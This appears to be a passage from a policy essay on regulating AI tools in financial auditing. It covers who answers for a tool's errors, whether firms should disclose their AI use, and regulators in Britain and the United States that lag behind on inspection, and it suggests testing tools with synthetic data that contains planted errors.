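The law is clearest about responsibility. ICAS's *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* confirms that in Britain the audit firm and the individual who signs the audit remain accountable for any AI they use. The SEC's chief accountant's office said in December that company managers can't pass responsibility for the accounts to a technology supplier, according to Para's *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), a Turkish news report. Often, though, nobody answers for the tool across all the audits that use it. Naming someone takes little effort, but could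 simply create a person to blame. That person would need access to the error reports and the power to withdraw the tool.

Disclosure responds to a lack of confidence in AI. The Irish Times reports a survey by the Centre for Public Interest Audit, a research group for large audit firms, in which 23% of audit committee chairs, who appoint and oversee a company's auditors, had limited confidence in it. But a statement that "the auditor used AI" would soon appear in nearly every report, and readers would learn almost nothing from it. It could even work as advertising. It would be more useful for auditors to name the parts of the audit where they relied on a tool without checking each item, and to describe how their firm had tested the tool. Firms may object that shareholders would misread this, which is a good reason to start with audit committees, since they can ask questions.

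Outside inspectors matter because all the other requirements depend on firms reporting honestly about their own tools, but inspection is still catching up. DataSnipper, which sells audit software, reports that inspections of audit files run about a year behind, and that the FRC planned to review the use of generative AI at Britain's eight largest firms later in 2026. KPMG gave the FRC only a high-level overview of its experiment. In the United States, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that the PCAOB created a "Super Intelligence Unit" among its enforcement teams on 10 November. But *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Corso, 2026) reports that in June the PCAOB proposed dropping quality control rules, including one that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their systems.

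Firms and suppliers may resist giving inspectors access to a tool because it could expose client data or trade secrets. Inspectors can avoid much of this risk by bringing synthetic data for a made-up company. They could give the firm a payments file with known errors, leave out the receipts ledger, and see whether the tool reports the missing ledger or lists as owed money that a supplier has already returned.
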